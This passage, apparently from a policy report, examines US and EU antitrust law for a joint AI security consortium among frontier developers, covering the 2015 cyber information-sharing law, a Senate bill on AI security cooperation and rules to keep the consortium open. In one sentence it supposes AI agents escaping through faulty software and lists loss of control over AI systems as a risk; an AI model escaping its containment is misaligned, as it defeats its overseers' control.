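The act does not stop anyone from suing, and a registered venture can still lose under the rule of reason. The act also excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict how members sell their products. Members may exchange information about costs, sales or prices only if the research reasonably requires it. The act probably does not cover coordinated pauses either, and Felstead suggests amending it to allow short, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.

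Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the act is of little use to AI developers because their researchers need to cooperate quickly and without formal contracts. This criticism is fair when two engineers at different companies want to compare notes on a new attack. It applies much less to a consortium, whose members would sign one contract at the start and do their joint work under it.

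### Is the 2015 cybersecurity law still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private companies to share signs of a cyber threat and defensive measures, and to help each other investigate, without violating antitrust law. The consortium could use it to warn members that thieves were trying to copy model weights, or that agents were escaping through faulty software. The Act would be a weaker basis for sharing evidence that a model can help someone design a biological weapon, because such misuse does not threaten a computer system. In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December.

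According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law originally ran until 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension was part of a temporary funding bill that became law on 2 September.

The House of Representatives has voted to extend the law through 2035 as part of its annual defence bill, which passed by 216 to 212, according to Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. The extension has met more resistance in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In early December Congress was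 still negotiating over the budget, and the White House had already sent its requests for another temporary funding bill, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Another short extension of the law therefore seems possible.

A lapse in the law would not make sharing illegal. The ordinary rules would apply again, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC had already said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity sharing. According to Just Security, the statute may have made companies more certain of what they were allowed to do without changing it much. But a cautious company lawyer might stop the alerts during a lapse. The consortium should get legal advice in advance on which alerts can continue, so that members don't argue about it during an attack.

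### Does legal uncertainty keep the companies apart?

Just Security's main argument is that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they can't quickly find out what the law allows. Antitrust advice depends on the facts of each case, and a busy researcher may give up before the lawyers have finished. The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had included "safety zones", but frontier developers might not have qualified for them. One required the partners to have a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, and another required at least three independent research efforts that could replace theirs.

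The best evidence for the argument concerns distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

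Other evidence suggests that the law is not such a large obstacle. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the same year. Companies also have a reason to blame antitrust law for their reluctance, since they would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part. It also discloses that its authors developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the current bill and advised its sponsors.

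The companies disagree about how much legal help they need. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). His colleague Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Lehane's view is that collective safety outweighs the need for an exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*), but that is a statement about priorities and would not help much in court.

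Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own. Anyone can file a lawsuit, so this one is little evidence of how a court will rule, but it shows that companies can face a claim within days of discussing a slowdown in public.

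The Justice Department has not said how it would treat a joint security laboratory. In April 2026 the acting head of its antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The same month, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. It has been much less sympathetic to a joint slowdown and dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A consortium that only did research would have a better chance of approval than one that also coordinated releases.

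The founders could ask the Justice Department for a business review before they start. The department would either say whether it currently intended to sue or decline to answer. Reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent flaw but acceptable for an organisation that still has to hire its staff. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the department could later change its mind.

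### The bill in Congress

Just Security supports the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. It would let companies exchange information and assistance on six kinds of AI security risk, including theft by hostile states, help with dangerous weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and personnel, so it would cover secondments as well as reports.

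The bill would also let companies agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first give the Justice Department confidential written notice of the risk and the scope of the delay. This would go well beyond the law on research ventures, which leaves coordinated delays open to antitrust challenge.

To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the activity had another purpose. A company that receives information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies' cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase security risks overall.

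The bill's ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to delays. An agreement that mainly served to keep a competitor out would still fail the test of purpose, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by extending the ban to delays.

Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House, 2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. Its lead sponsor, Bob Latta, had also offered an earlier version as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Kitson reported in September that the Senate bill was said to be part of a defence act, but Congress has not confirmed this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December. If the antitrust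 bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Schiff, though his party may not make the bill a priority.

### Could the consortium become a club?

Smaller developers have reason to worry about research that their largest competitors control. Cohere has a similar objection to the planned Standards Authority. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. China Daily mocked Amodei's proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

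A consortium could harm outsiders without refusing anyone membership. It might charge dues that only rich companies can afford, give members a long head start on security fixes, or design a test that a model can pass only if its developer keeps the weights secret. Open-weight models would fail such a test no matter how careful their developers were, and those developers would lose much of their market if cloud companies hosted only models that had passed.

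American courts have dealt with exclusive clubs before. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its rules let members keep out their local competitors. An AI consortium could avoid a similar case, and treat smaller developers more fairly, with rules like these:

- Any developer that accepts the membership contract can join. A company that fails a security requirement gets written reasons, time to fix the problem and an appeal to someone who does not work for a member.
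- Dues depend on revenue, with the exemption for small companies suggested earlier.
- Outsiders get urgent security fixes at the same time as members, and the consortium may not charge a company more for a licence because it competes with a member.
- Open-weight developers and independent scientists help to design any test that affects open models. The test measures danger, not whether the developer follows a particular business model.
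- Members may not ask customers, insurers or cloud companies to boycott developers that have not joined.

The consortium could still keep a start-up with poor security out of the inner group for sensitive reports, provided it held large members to the same standard.

### Joint research under EU law

The European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition but allows an exception when the benefits are large enough. According to its 2023 regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, such work is likely to give consumers better or cheaper products, and to promote technical progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

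The regulation automatically exempts a research agreement between competitors if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed that in a market for frontier models. Work on secure chips might still qualify, because most frontier developers do not sell chips. Partners must generally have full access to the final results, and they lose the exemption if they fix prices or limit output.

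Research outside the exemption can still be lawful. The partners would have to show that it brings progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. They would first judge for themselves whether the research meets these conditions. If the European Commission disagreed, it could fine each partner up to 10 per cent of that partner's worldwide revenue.

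In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over talks with Daimler about technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had agreed not to compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission accepted other parts of the cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and jointly developed software to control the dose. Similarly, AI developers could probably build a containment tool together, but they could not agree to limit containment to what a regulator required.
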